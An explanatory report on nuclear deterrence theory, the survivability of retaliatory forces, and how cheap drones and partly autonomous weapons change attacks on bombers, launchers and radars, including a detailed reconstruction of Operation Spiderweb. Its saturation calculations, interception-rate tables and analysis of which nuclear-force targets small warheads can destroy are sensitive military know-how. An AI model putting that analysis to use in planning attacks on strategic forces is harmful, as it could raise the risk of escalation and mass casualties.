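# Cheap Autonomous Weapons and the Survival of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces

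## How the ability to strike back deters a nuclear attack

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect nuclear retaliation. The nine states with nuclear weapons rely on some mixture of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers to retaliate. These delivery systems, which carry weapons towards their targets, make up a state's retaliatory force together with the weapons themselves and the communications that link them to political leaders. How well the threat of retaliation deters an attack depends on the force's survivability, the likelihood that its delivery systems would still be usable after an enemy attack.

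Cheap drones have recently become a danger to nuclear retaliatory forces. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to destroy Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Whether such attacks could undermine deterrence, or would only destroy some expensive aircraft, depends on what a retaliatory force must be able to do. Much of the theory on this question dates from the years around 1960, when American strategists were worried about Soviet missiles and the vulnerability of their own parked bombers.

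### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with retaliation that would do more damage than the attack could gain. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail or bring losses too heavy to justify it. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. An army dug in along a border deters mainly by denial, while a missile aimed at the enemy's capital deters mainly by punishment. Protecting a nuclear force involves both, because a concrete shelter that stops an attacker from destroying the missile inside also preserves the threat of retaliation.

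Battles with conventional weapons are hard to predict, so an enemy may doubt that a conventional threat would succeed. Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls such threats "contestable". An enemy can have little doubt about the damage a nuclear warhead would do if it reached a city, but may doubt that the warhead would survive long enough to be launched.

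This is why strategists attach so much importance to the second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered an attack. An enemy who wants to prevent it must attack the weapons themselves. Attacking a state's nuclear forces rather than its cities is called counterforce, and a disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate in any serious way. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three physical reasons why a disarming strike is so difficult. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. Each does so much damage that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker. Missile defences also let some missiles through, so the attacker has to expect that the surviving weapons will reach their targets.

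Owning nuclear weapons does not automatically bring these advantages. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence depended on "being able to strike back in spite of" an attack, rather than on the number of bombers or missiles a state owned before a war. The essay disputed a belief then common on both sides of the Atlantic, that two nuclear-armed states would hold each other in check whatever the details. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, reached a wider readership when *Foreign Affairs* published the essay in January 1959.

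Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Russia armed with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside a bomb crater, he replied, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. Survival was also only one of six requirements. A retaliatory system had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences, and destroy a target that might be sheltered or evacuated. A system could meet one requirement and fail another. Submarines, for instance, were likely to survive an attack but hard to send orders to.

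Wohlstetter also estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an enemy missile that might destroy it, if nothing else protected it, cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. Spreading the bombers over more bases could not by itself remove this advantage, because an extra base cost more than an extra missile.

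A vulnerable arsenal can invite attack. Wohlstetter thought of deterrence as a comparison of risks. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Its leaders could see striking first as the smaller risk if they believed a surprise attack would hold their losses well below that figure, and if the alternative was a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through their satellite states, or an American attack they thought was coming anyway.

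### When striking first looks safer

First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. A study for RAND treats it as a matter of degree, as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear first strike over some long period. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, turned Wohlstetter's comparison of risks into a formula. A simplified version shows where the pressure to strike first comes from.

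Suppose a state considers only two options, striking now or waiting. If it strikes first it suffers a loss L1, the damage done by whatever enemy weapons survive. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it suffers a loss L2. If it waits and peace holds, it loses nothing. Let q be its own estimate of the probability that the enemy will strike. Striking costs L1 for certain. Waiting costs L2 with probability q, an expected loss of q × L2. Striking first looks better when

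q × L2 > L1, or in other words when q > L1/L2.

If the enemy's retaliatory force is secure, striking first saves very little. With L1 at 90 and L2 at 100, the threshold is 0.9, so a government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before it preferred to strike first. If the enemy's force becomes vulnerable and L1 drops to 30, the threshold drops to 0.3, and an ambiguous radar reading during a crisis might be enough. Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. When L1 equals L2, the threshold is 1, and even a state certain that an attack is coming gains nothing by pre-empting it.

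| Situation | L1 | L2 | Cost of peace | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy force secure | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Enemy force vulnerable | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Enemy adds powerful but exposed missiles | 90 | 150 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enemy force vulnerable, and peace is going badly | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.125 |

The third row follows Ellsberg's example of a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would greatly increase the damage from an American first strike, which raises the Soviet L2, but they would add almost nothing to American retaliation, because a Soviet first strike would destroy them on the ground. The Soviet threshold therefore falls, and the additional missiles make the United States less safe. The last row drops the assumption that a country loses nothing by waiting if no nuclear attack comes. If it would still lose 20, say through defeat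 in a conventional war, the threshold becomes (L1 − 20)/(L2 − 20). This lowers the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.875 against a secure force, but by more than half against a vulnerable one.

In each case, a state is tempted to attack when its enemy's forces are vulnerable. A government that leaves its own nuclear forces exposed therefore makes an attack on itself more likely.

The model reduces every kind of destruction to one number and assumes a single decision-maker who knows the numbers. It allows only all-out attack or waiting, although a frightened government could also disperse its forces, negotiate, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It also omits the limited or early nuclear use that a weaker state might consider. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the worry that small nuclear states have reason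 to "go early and go massively" before they lose their arsenals. Ellsberg noted that American estimates of Soviet calculations could be badly wrong, that the calculations could change, and that an attack might come from impulse, poor coordination or a disobedient subordinate. He thought the model was useful as "a machine for asking useful questions" but not for answering them.

The model also takes q as given, but each side's estimate of q depends on what it thinks the other side fears. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because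 he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling asked whether fear of each other's fear could drive two rational players to war. He scored peace at 1, a simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise at 0.5 and being surprised at −0.5, and gave each side a known probability of attacking irrationally. When that probability is 0.2 on both sides, waiting has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both wait, and the fear of each other's fear gives them no further reason to attack. If one side's probability rises to 0.8, its opponent does better by attacking in self-defence. The first side can foresee this, so both attack. Fully informed, calculating players therefore switch from peace to war at a threshold rather than spiralling into war gradually.

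The spiral returns when governments are nervous or have to depend on imperfect warning. A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given amount of money, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. That makes an attack by mistake more likely, which gives its opponent a reason to accept more false alarms too. This can happen even if both governments are rational and neither wants a war.

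Schelling's remedy was to protect both sides' retaliatory weapons. A balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two hundred bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving. In a later essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), he added that the two superpowers had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it.

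### How each kind of delivery system survives

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft with a missile inside. Its location is known, but it is hardened so that an attacker has to land a powerful explosion very close to it to destroy it. American planners generally assume that an attack would use two nuclear warheads for each silo, according to Acton and Panda (2026) in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*. The United States and Russia also keep land-based missiles on high alert so that they could fire them before an incoming attack destroyed them all.

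Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile. They are far less protected than silos and rely on movement to survive, because knowing where one was yesterday may not help an attacker find it today. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an essay by the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, attributes the Russian and Chinese preference for them partly to geography, since both are land powers with room to hide vehicles, in Russia's case in the taiga. Leaders can also communicate more easily with a launcher on land than with a submerged submarine.

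Ballistic-missile submarines, most of them nuclear-powered, carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by hiding in the open ocean. Britain and France rely mainly on them. Schelling thought it was good for both superpowers to have them, because a submarine that nobody can find can still fire after an attack and so does not need to fire first. An enemy who knows this has less reason to panic. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but suggested that Americans should also hope the problem had no solution.

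A bomber on an airfield is unprotected and easy to find, so it needs enough warning to take off before an attack arrives. Unlike a missile, it can be sent up on doubtful evidence and called back. Keeping bombers permanently in the air is expensive. Wohlstetter found from congressional hearings in the 1950s that American bombers averaged 31 flying hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and that some of those hours were flown without bombs on board. Many Americans then believed that a third of the force was always airborne and ready for combat.

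An attacker therefore needs accuracy and explosive power against a silo, knowledge of the target's present location against a launcher or a submarine, and surprise against a bomber. A weapon that provides one of these may be useless against the other targets, which is a reason for states to keep more than one kind of delivery system. A larger force is also harder to destroy. Schelling supposed that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. Cutting a force of 200 to 100 would then take about 200 attacking missiles, cutting 400 to 100 about 800, and cutting 800 to 100 about 2,400.

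### Is secure retaliation durable?

Arguments about the survival of nuclear forces often treat three separate questions as one: whether an attacker can destroy some of the weapons, whether it can destroy nearly all of them, and whether leaders believe that it can. In the threshold model, destroying some weapons may barely lower L1, because a few surviving warheads can still ruin the attacker's cities. Destroying nearly all of them lowers L1 sharply. Belief matters separately because governments act on their estimates. A state may put its force on hair-trigger alert because it wrongly thinks the force is exposed, or attack because it wrongly thinks it can disarm its enemy.

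Strategists disagree about how much retaliation deterrence requires. Press describes an optimistic camp, including McGeorge Bundy and Kenneth Waltz, who held that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter most rational governments. Pessimists answer that deterrence has to hold against the most aggressive enemy in the worst crisis, and that retaliation should be assured. Governments have mostly sided with the pessimists about their own forces. China was the exception for years, but according to Press it has since begun to build a force that can assure retaliation.

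The larger dispute is over whether technology is making assured retaliation harder to maintain. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that it is, and that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Their best evidence concerns silos. In a policy brief based on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they calculated that a single American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. Press later put the chance of two warheads from a land-based Minuteman III missile destroying a Russian silo at roughly 79 per cent in 1985 and 96 per cent today. The chance rose because the typical miss distance fell from 183 metres to about 120.

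Accuracy has such a large effect because the destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its yield. If the miss distance is halved, a warhead with one-eighth of the yield can destroy the same target. With enough accuracy, the attacker may not need a nuclear weapon at all. Press expected that states would soon be able to carry out counterforce strikes mostly with conventional weapons, which would spare civilians and so might make states less reluctant to attempt them.

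The argument that hidden forces are becoming easier to find rests on trends in sensing: more satellites and drones, wider use of the electromagnetic spectrum, longer unbroken observation, and software that picks out faint patterns in large amounts of data. Lieber and Press pointed out that concealment had failed before, since the United States had at times during the Cold War trailed every deployed Soviet ballistic-missile submarine. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Gottemoeller forecast that all five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years. Every new missile would then be a target as soon as it was deployed, and commanders would face pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

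The case that submarines and mobile launchers are vulnerable is weaker than the case about silos. A silo does not move, so an analyst can calculate its chance of surviving an attack from yield, accuracy and the strength of the concrete. There is no comparable public estimate of the chance of finding a whole fleet of submarines or a whole force of mobile launchers at the same moment, as a disarming strike would require. Lieber and Press themselves called the search for mobile forces "a major challenge". They also thought that the most powerful countries should be able to keep survivable forces, and expected weaker states with small arsenals to have more difficulty.

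Others think that states can keep hiding their nuclear forces as detection improves. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept that small satellites and machine learning may expose launchers, submarines and bombers. They add that the same technologies offer new means of deception, and that large constellations of cheap satellites would be harder to destroy than the few big ones now used for warning and communications. Acton and Panda describe a school of American analysts who think the great powers cannot escape being vulnerable to one another, because a state that sees its force becoming exposed "can—and will" respond, if necessary by building more weapons. On this view, an arms race is a greater danger than a successful disarming strike. Acton and Panda decline to say which school is right, because eighty years without nuclear use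 have left very little evidence to settle the question.

The two camps disagree less about how secure governments will believe their nuclear forces to be. Press notes that artificial intelligence may prove as useful for fooling sensors as for interpreting their data, but that even people who think so concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident those forces can survive. Acton and Panda similarly write that Chinese surveillance might threaten American submarines "or at least" appear to. A government has to set its alert levels long before it can know whether such a threat is real or only apparent.

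## What cheap autonomous weapons change about attacking nuclear forces

An attack on a bomber, a missile launcher or a submarine has six stages, whether the weapon costs a thousand dollars or two million. The attacker has to find the target, get a weapon within range, navigate to the area, recognise the target, do enough damage and confirm the result. If each stage succeeded four times in five, the whole attack would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

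Low prices let an attacker send many weapons and accept heavy losses on the way, but this doesn't help if every weapon flies to an airfield the bombers left the day before. Autonomy, in which software does some of an operator's work, helps mainly with navigating and recognizing targets.

### Weapons and prices

Small quadcopters are the cheapest of these weapons. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a remote pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The Osa, a Ukrainian model that flew in Operation Spiderweb, lifts 3.3 kilograms and stays in the air for at most fifteen minutes, so even at top speed it would cover less than 40 kilometres.

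A long-range one-way attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran and which costs as little as $20,000, according to The Cipher Brief's *America Fighting Wrong Drone War*. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine's Zozulya has a range of 1,600 kilometres.

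Surface drone boats carry much heavier explosive charges. Ukraine's seven-metre Magura V7 can wait at sea for days, and *Autonomous Systems Wage War* recounts that human operators used one to shoot down two Russian fighters in May 2025. Uncrewed underwater vehicles are harder to detect but also harder to steer remotely, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater.

| Class | Example | Range | Payload | Approximate price |
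|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | Osa | under 40 km | 3.3 kg | hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 | up to about 2,000 km | about 50 kg | from $20,000 |
| Surface drone boat | Magura V5 | about 800 km | about 300 kg | $250,000–300,000 |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicle | Marichka | about 1,000 km | undisclosed | $430,000 |
| Cruise missile | Tomahawk | about 1,600 km | about 450 kg | $2 million |

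These prices are estimates from manufacturers and the press, and those for the two Ukrainian naval craft date from 2023. The prices cover only the weapon, not the intelligence work or the people who launch it.

Cruise missiles could already do much of this. The United States has had Tomahawks since the 1980s, and they fly about as far as a Shahed and carry a much larger warhead. But an attacker could buy a hundred Shaheds for the price of one Tomahawk. The two classes are also becoming harder to tell apart. Ukrainian military intelligence counts Russia's new jet-powered Geran-5 drone as a small cruise missile, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Long-range drones have therefore done more to increase the number of weapons an attacker can send, and the number of states that can afford them, than to expand what an attacker can hit.

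### What the software does and what a person still decides

A person steers a remote-controlled weapon and chooses what it hits. A semi-autonomous weapon carries out some steps without a human, such as navigation or the final approach, but a person still selects or approves the target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. A Shahed flying to coordinates that an officer entered before launch counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it.

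Most of the automation in the war in Ukraine has been semi-autonomous. In spring 2026, operators of Russian drones with optical homing still chose the target, which the drone then pursued, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Even so, autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. An attacker needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, and fewer than two at 75 per cent.

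Software also sorts surveillance video. Ukraine's Avengers platform identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, but people validate the targets and decide which to attack with scarce munitions, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. Fear of accidents is one reason to keep people involved. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, from 2025, a Ukrainian team said it had left automatic firing off because the weapon might hit its own side.

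By late 2026 there were exceptions. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ukraine officially fields no such weapons, but the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human decision (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has cautioned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027.

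Full autonomy matters less against nuclear forces than this debate might suggest, because airfields, silos and submarine bases are fixed and planners can choose them as targets months ahead. Software that selects its own targets would be most useful against mobile launchers, or against aircraft that park in different places from day to day.

### Finding the target and getting within range

Cheap satellites have done more than cheap drones to make nuclear forces easier to find. Fetter and Sankaran compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993, which cost $200 million each and showed details down to ten metres, with today's SkySats, which cost less than $5 million each and show details down to half a metre. A constellation of 21 SkySats photographs a given place six times a day on average. A government without spy satellites can now buy pictures that would show bombers on a runway.

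*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, points out that private organisations found China's new silo fields in commercial images. Mobile targets are harder to find, because even six images a day leave an average gap of four hours, in which a vehicle can drive a long way.

Distance used to protect a target even after an enemy had found it. Erath (2025) writes in *What Ukraine's Drone Attack Means for Nuclear Deterrence* that Russia had moved its bombers far beyond the reach of Ukrainian forces, yet Ukraine still hit them. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. An attacker can cover such a distance by flying long-range drones through the defender's air defences or by smuggling short-range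 drones close to the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled in remotely controlled quadcopters that cost very little compared with the bombers. Israel also smuggled drones into Iran before its June 2025 attack.

Smuggled weapons don't need long range, but smuggling them takes long preparation and risks discovery. Spiderweb took 18 months to plan, and Israel's operation followed years of intelligence work. A customs inspection or an informer can end such an attack before the first launch, and the defender will then search for others like it. Both operations used cheap weapons but depended on intelligence services that few states have.

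*Is the Hunt Back On?* notes that Tomahawk and air-launched JASSM cruise missiles also lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China, and that a war might already have used up the stock on other targets. Some Chinese academics have argued that the remoteness of the country's nuclear forces would limit drones as well, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*.

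### Navigation and recognition

Many drones depend on satellite navigation or a radio link to a pilot, and a defender can jam both. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV drone team for six months, came away "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming so often cut the link. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) contrasts his experience with the autonomous drones that were hitting Russian supply lines by July 2026.

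Autonomy lets drones keep attacking when their radio link is jammed, but so far with mixed results. On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs, where Ukrainian jammers were blocking satellite navigation and radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said the drones therefore relied on their own guidance and target selection and hit the city essentially at random. The attack killed nine people and damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Beskrestnov cited the scattered hits as evidence that the drones were selecting their own targets, although drones that had lost their way might leave a similar pattern. Either way, weapons that perform like this can terrorise a city but are poorly suited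 to destroying particular aircraft on a particular airfield.

Software recognises a target more easily when it is large, in the open and distinctive in outline, like a heavy bomber. According to The Decoder, automatic recognition now works at up to two kilometres. It is less dependable in surroundings that differ from the training images. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, noted that people still had to modify and retrain the models for new or complex environments. A state planning to attack an enemy's nuclear base can seldom rehearse there, and decoys or covers may change the images its software receives during the attack.

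### Saturation

An attacker saturates a defence by sending more weapons than it can stop. Suppose that each weapon gets through independently with probability p. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1 and n at 20, the probability that at least one weapon gets through is 88 per cent. A defence that stops nine weapons in ten would therefore probably lose the target, if one hit is enough to destroy it.

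Ukraine's results give some idea of real interception rates. In December 2026 its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were stopping at least 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 per cent of the propeller-driven ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). In September the rate for jet-powered drones had been about 55 per cent.

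| Share the defence stops | p | Weapons needed for a 90% chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (propeller-driven, December 2026) | 0.05 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 22 |
| 80% (jet-powered, December 2026) | 0.2 | 11 |
| 55% (jet-powered, September 2026) | 0.45 | 4 |

At the lowest quoted price, 45 Shaheds cost $900,000, less than half as much as one Tomahawk. The interception rates are official figures from Ukraine, which has years of practice, and a base far from any front might intercept a smaller share. But a drone that gets past the defences may still miss.

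Weapons in a real attack seldom succeed or fail independently, because one cause can defeat them all. They may share a software fault, run into the same jamming or rely on the same outdated photograph. Suppose that jamming stops every drone on half of all days, and that on the other days each drone has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. Each drone's average chance, p, is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one of 20 gets through falls from 88 per cent to 49 per cent, and sending more drones cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

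The attacker can also benefit when each drone's chance of getting through depends on how many others are sent. A battery with 20 interceptors might stop the first 20 drones and have nothing left to fire at the next ten. The naval strategist Wayne Hughes built his salvo equations on the idea that a defence can stop only a limited number of weapons at once, and Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses them to help explain the "mass effect" of cheap drones. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described drone swarms in 2021 as a way to overwhelm the defences around missile launchers and their supporting installations.

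The formula gives the chance of hitting one target. If an attacker sends 20 drones against each of ten bombers, again with p at 0.1, the chance of hitting all ten is only 27 per cent.

### Why small warheads threaten aircraft but not silos

A parked bomber has a thin metal skin and may have fuel on board, so a charge of a few kilograms can destroy it or ground it for months. Mobile launchers have little more protection, and the same is true of the fixed radars and satellite ground stations that would warn of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative thinks the radars and ground stations are more suitable targets for drones than silos, which drones are "unlikely to destroy".

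The distance at which an explosion produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead releases about two million times as much energy as a Shahed drone's 50 kilograms of high explosive, but its destructive radius is only about 126 times as large. If the warhead could crush a certain silo from 150 metres away, the drone would have to explode within about 1.2 metres to produce the same peak pressure. Even this comparison overstates the drone's effect, because the pressure from its charge would last for a much shorter time. Sending a hundred drones would not solve the problem, since the force of successive small explosions does not add up to that of a single large one.

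Analysts disagree about whether heavier conventional weapons could destroy a silo. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping missiles in American silos, holds that those silos would survive anything short of multiple strikes by high-yield nuclear warheads. *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites technical studies in which very accurate American cruise missiles are about as effective against Chinese silos as nuclear warheads. Those missiles carry roughly nine times the payload of a Shahed, so even if the studies are right, their results do not apply to cheap drones.

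### Confirming the result

An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to know which weapons are left. A remotely piloted drone sends back video until it hits, and commercial satellites can photograph the damage afterwards. According to an analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites, Russia also assesses its strikes using footage that Ukrainian civilians post online. But a picture of an explosion does not show whether an aircraft will fly again. After Spiderweb, Ukrainian government sources reported 41 aircraft hit and "at least 13" destroyed.

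Autonomy makes this stage harder. A drone without a data link resists jamming, but it may leave no video or operator's log, according to the Small Wars Journal article. The attacker then learns less about what it has hit, and the victim may find it harder to prove who was responsible.

### Who can now attempt such an attack

For most of the nuclear age, a conventional attack on bombers deep inside a large country required long-range aircraft or missiles, which few states owned. Drones have lowered that barrier. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year, and much poorer states and armed groups can buy or build them in smaller numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Iran's drones have caused trouble for the far richer armed forces of the United States and the Gulf states. After Spiderweb, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing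 predicted that other countries without nuclear weapons would develop the means to strike nuclear forces.

The number of actors able to attempt an attack has probably grown much faster than the number able to carry one out well, because price was only part of the barrier. An armed group that can afford a hundred quadcopters may have no way of getting them to a bomber base, and experienced intelligence services carried out the two operations that succeeded in 2025.

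These newcomers may also aim for less than a disarming strike. The bombers that Ukraine attacked had been firing conventional missiles at its cities, so destroying each one helped Ukraine even if it didn't weaken Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Erath suggests that Ukraine also wanted to destroy some of the aircraft that might one day attack it with nuclear weapons.

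## Operation Spiderweb and the losses of Russia's bomber force

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) destroyed about a dozen aircraft in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025. Most were Tu-95s, large propeller-driven bombers, or Tu-22M3s, faster jets with a shorter range.

### How the bombers came within reach

For many years Russia kept its heavy bombers at two main bases, Engels-2 in the Saratov region and Ukrainka in the Far East. Ukrainian drones damaged at least two Tu-95s at Engels-2 in 2022 and hit a missile warehouse there in March 2025. Russian commanders then decided to spread the aircraft out but had few places to send them, according to *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025). Only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that a Tu-95 or Tu-160 needs, and only four could house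 such aircraft permanently. The commanders left some bombers where they were and moved others to Belaya, in Siberia, and Olenya, in the far north.

Lorenz and Piotrowski (2025) of the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) point out in *Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia* that distance protected the bombers from Ukraine's missiles and long-range drones. It did not protect them from drones smuggled into Russia. The bombers also stood close together in the open, because Russia had not yet built shelters for them.

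### The attack and its results at each base

The SBU hid the drones in containers on trucks, had the trucks parked near the bases and opened the containers by remote control. Ukraine says it used 117 drones.

Accounts differ on how much the drones relied on software. CSIS wrote a few days after the attack that they had found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft, but Ukraine's president said that each drone had its own pilot. The videos support him. Trench Art's *Confirmed—Ukraine's Drones Blew Up At Least 1/7th of Russia's Flyable Bombers* describes one drone diving under the wing of a Tu-95 loaded with missiles, which suggests that a person was steering. Both accounts could be partly right, since Ukrainian sources describe the software as a fallback for when a pilot's connection lagged or failed.

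Finding the aircraft was probably the easy part of the operation. Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, argued in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* that the SBU needed no American intelligence, because "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

Belaya, 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, suffered the heaviest losses. The drones destroyed at least four Tu-22M3s there and damaged at least one more, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. They also destroyed three or four Tu-95s. The day before, AviVector, which tracks Russian aircraft in satellite images, had counted 35 Tu-22M3s, six Tu-95s and seven Tu-160s at the base, so about five in six of the bombers there survived. At Olenya, 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine, the drones destroyed three or four more Tu-95s and an An-12 transport.

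At Ivanovo, 800 kilometres away, drones hit two A-50s, which carry a large radar for detecting aircraft and missiles and directing friendly planes. Russia has only about seven A-50s. Trench Art suggests that neither could fly and that Russia kept them for spare parts, but Starchak lists at least one A-50 as destroyed.

The other two attacks failed. Dyagilevo, the nearest of the five bases, is 500 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS initially thought that drones had hit some Tu-22M3s there, but later counts of destroyed aircraft include none from that base. The truck bound for Ukrainka exploded with several dozen drones on board, according to Lorenz and Piotrowski. The explosion saved one of Russia's two traditional bomber bases from attack. All the confirmed bomber losses came from Belaya and Olenya, so similar accidents there could have left Ukraine with almost nothing to show for 18 months of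 work.

Podvig thought that Ukraine had been careful to attack only the bombers that took part in raids on its territory, and had spared the Tu-160s. The seven intact Tu-160s at Belaya fit this explanation. But the SBU claimed to have attacked Tu-160s too, and the truck on its way to Ukrainka suggests that Ukraine was willing to strike a central base of the nuclear bomber force. Podvig acknowledged that Ukraine might have tried to attack other airfields.

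### How many aircraft the drones destroyed

The SBU's communiqué gave a figure of 41 aircraft, including Tu-95s, Tu-22M3s and an A-50, according to OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025). Ukraine's General Staff then confirmed 11 destroyed bombers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). The Russian government denied losing any aircraft and promised to repair the damage, while Russian military bloggers reported about a dozen lost or badly damaged.

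Outside analysts came close to the American figure for destroyed aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counted seven Tu-95s, four Tu-22M3s and one An-12 from official statements and several imagery analyses. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), counted eight Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s, with several more bombers probably damaged, according to RUSI's *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025). Trench Art's total of 14 is made up of 11 bombers, the An-12 and the two A-50s.

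The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann gives a higher figure in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters). He cites the defence-intelligence company Jane's, which confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were heavily damaged or destroyed.

Much of the disagreement arises because estimates count different things. Satellite photographs give a minimum for Russia's losses, because they clearly show burnt-out bombers but may not show smaller damage, such as a hole in a wing, that could keep an aircraft from flying again. Video from the drones is more likely to exaggerate losses, because it ends on impact and doesn't show the resulting damage. The best-supported estimate is that Russia lost 11 or 12 bombers and that the drones damaged perhaps eight to ten other aircraft. The public evidence does not support the figure of 41 aircraft.

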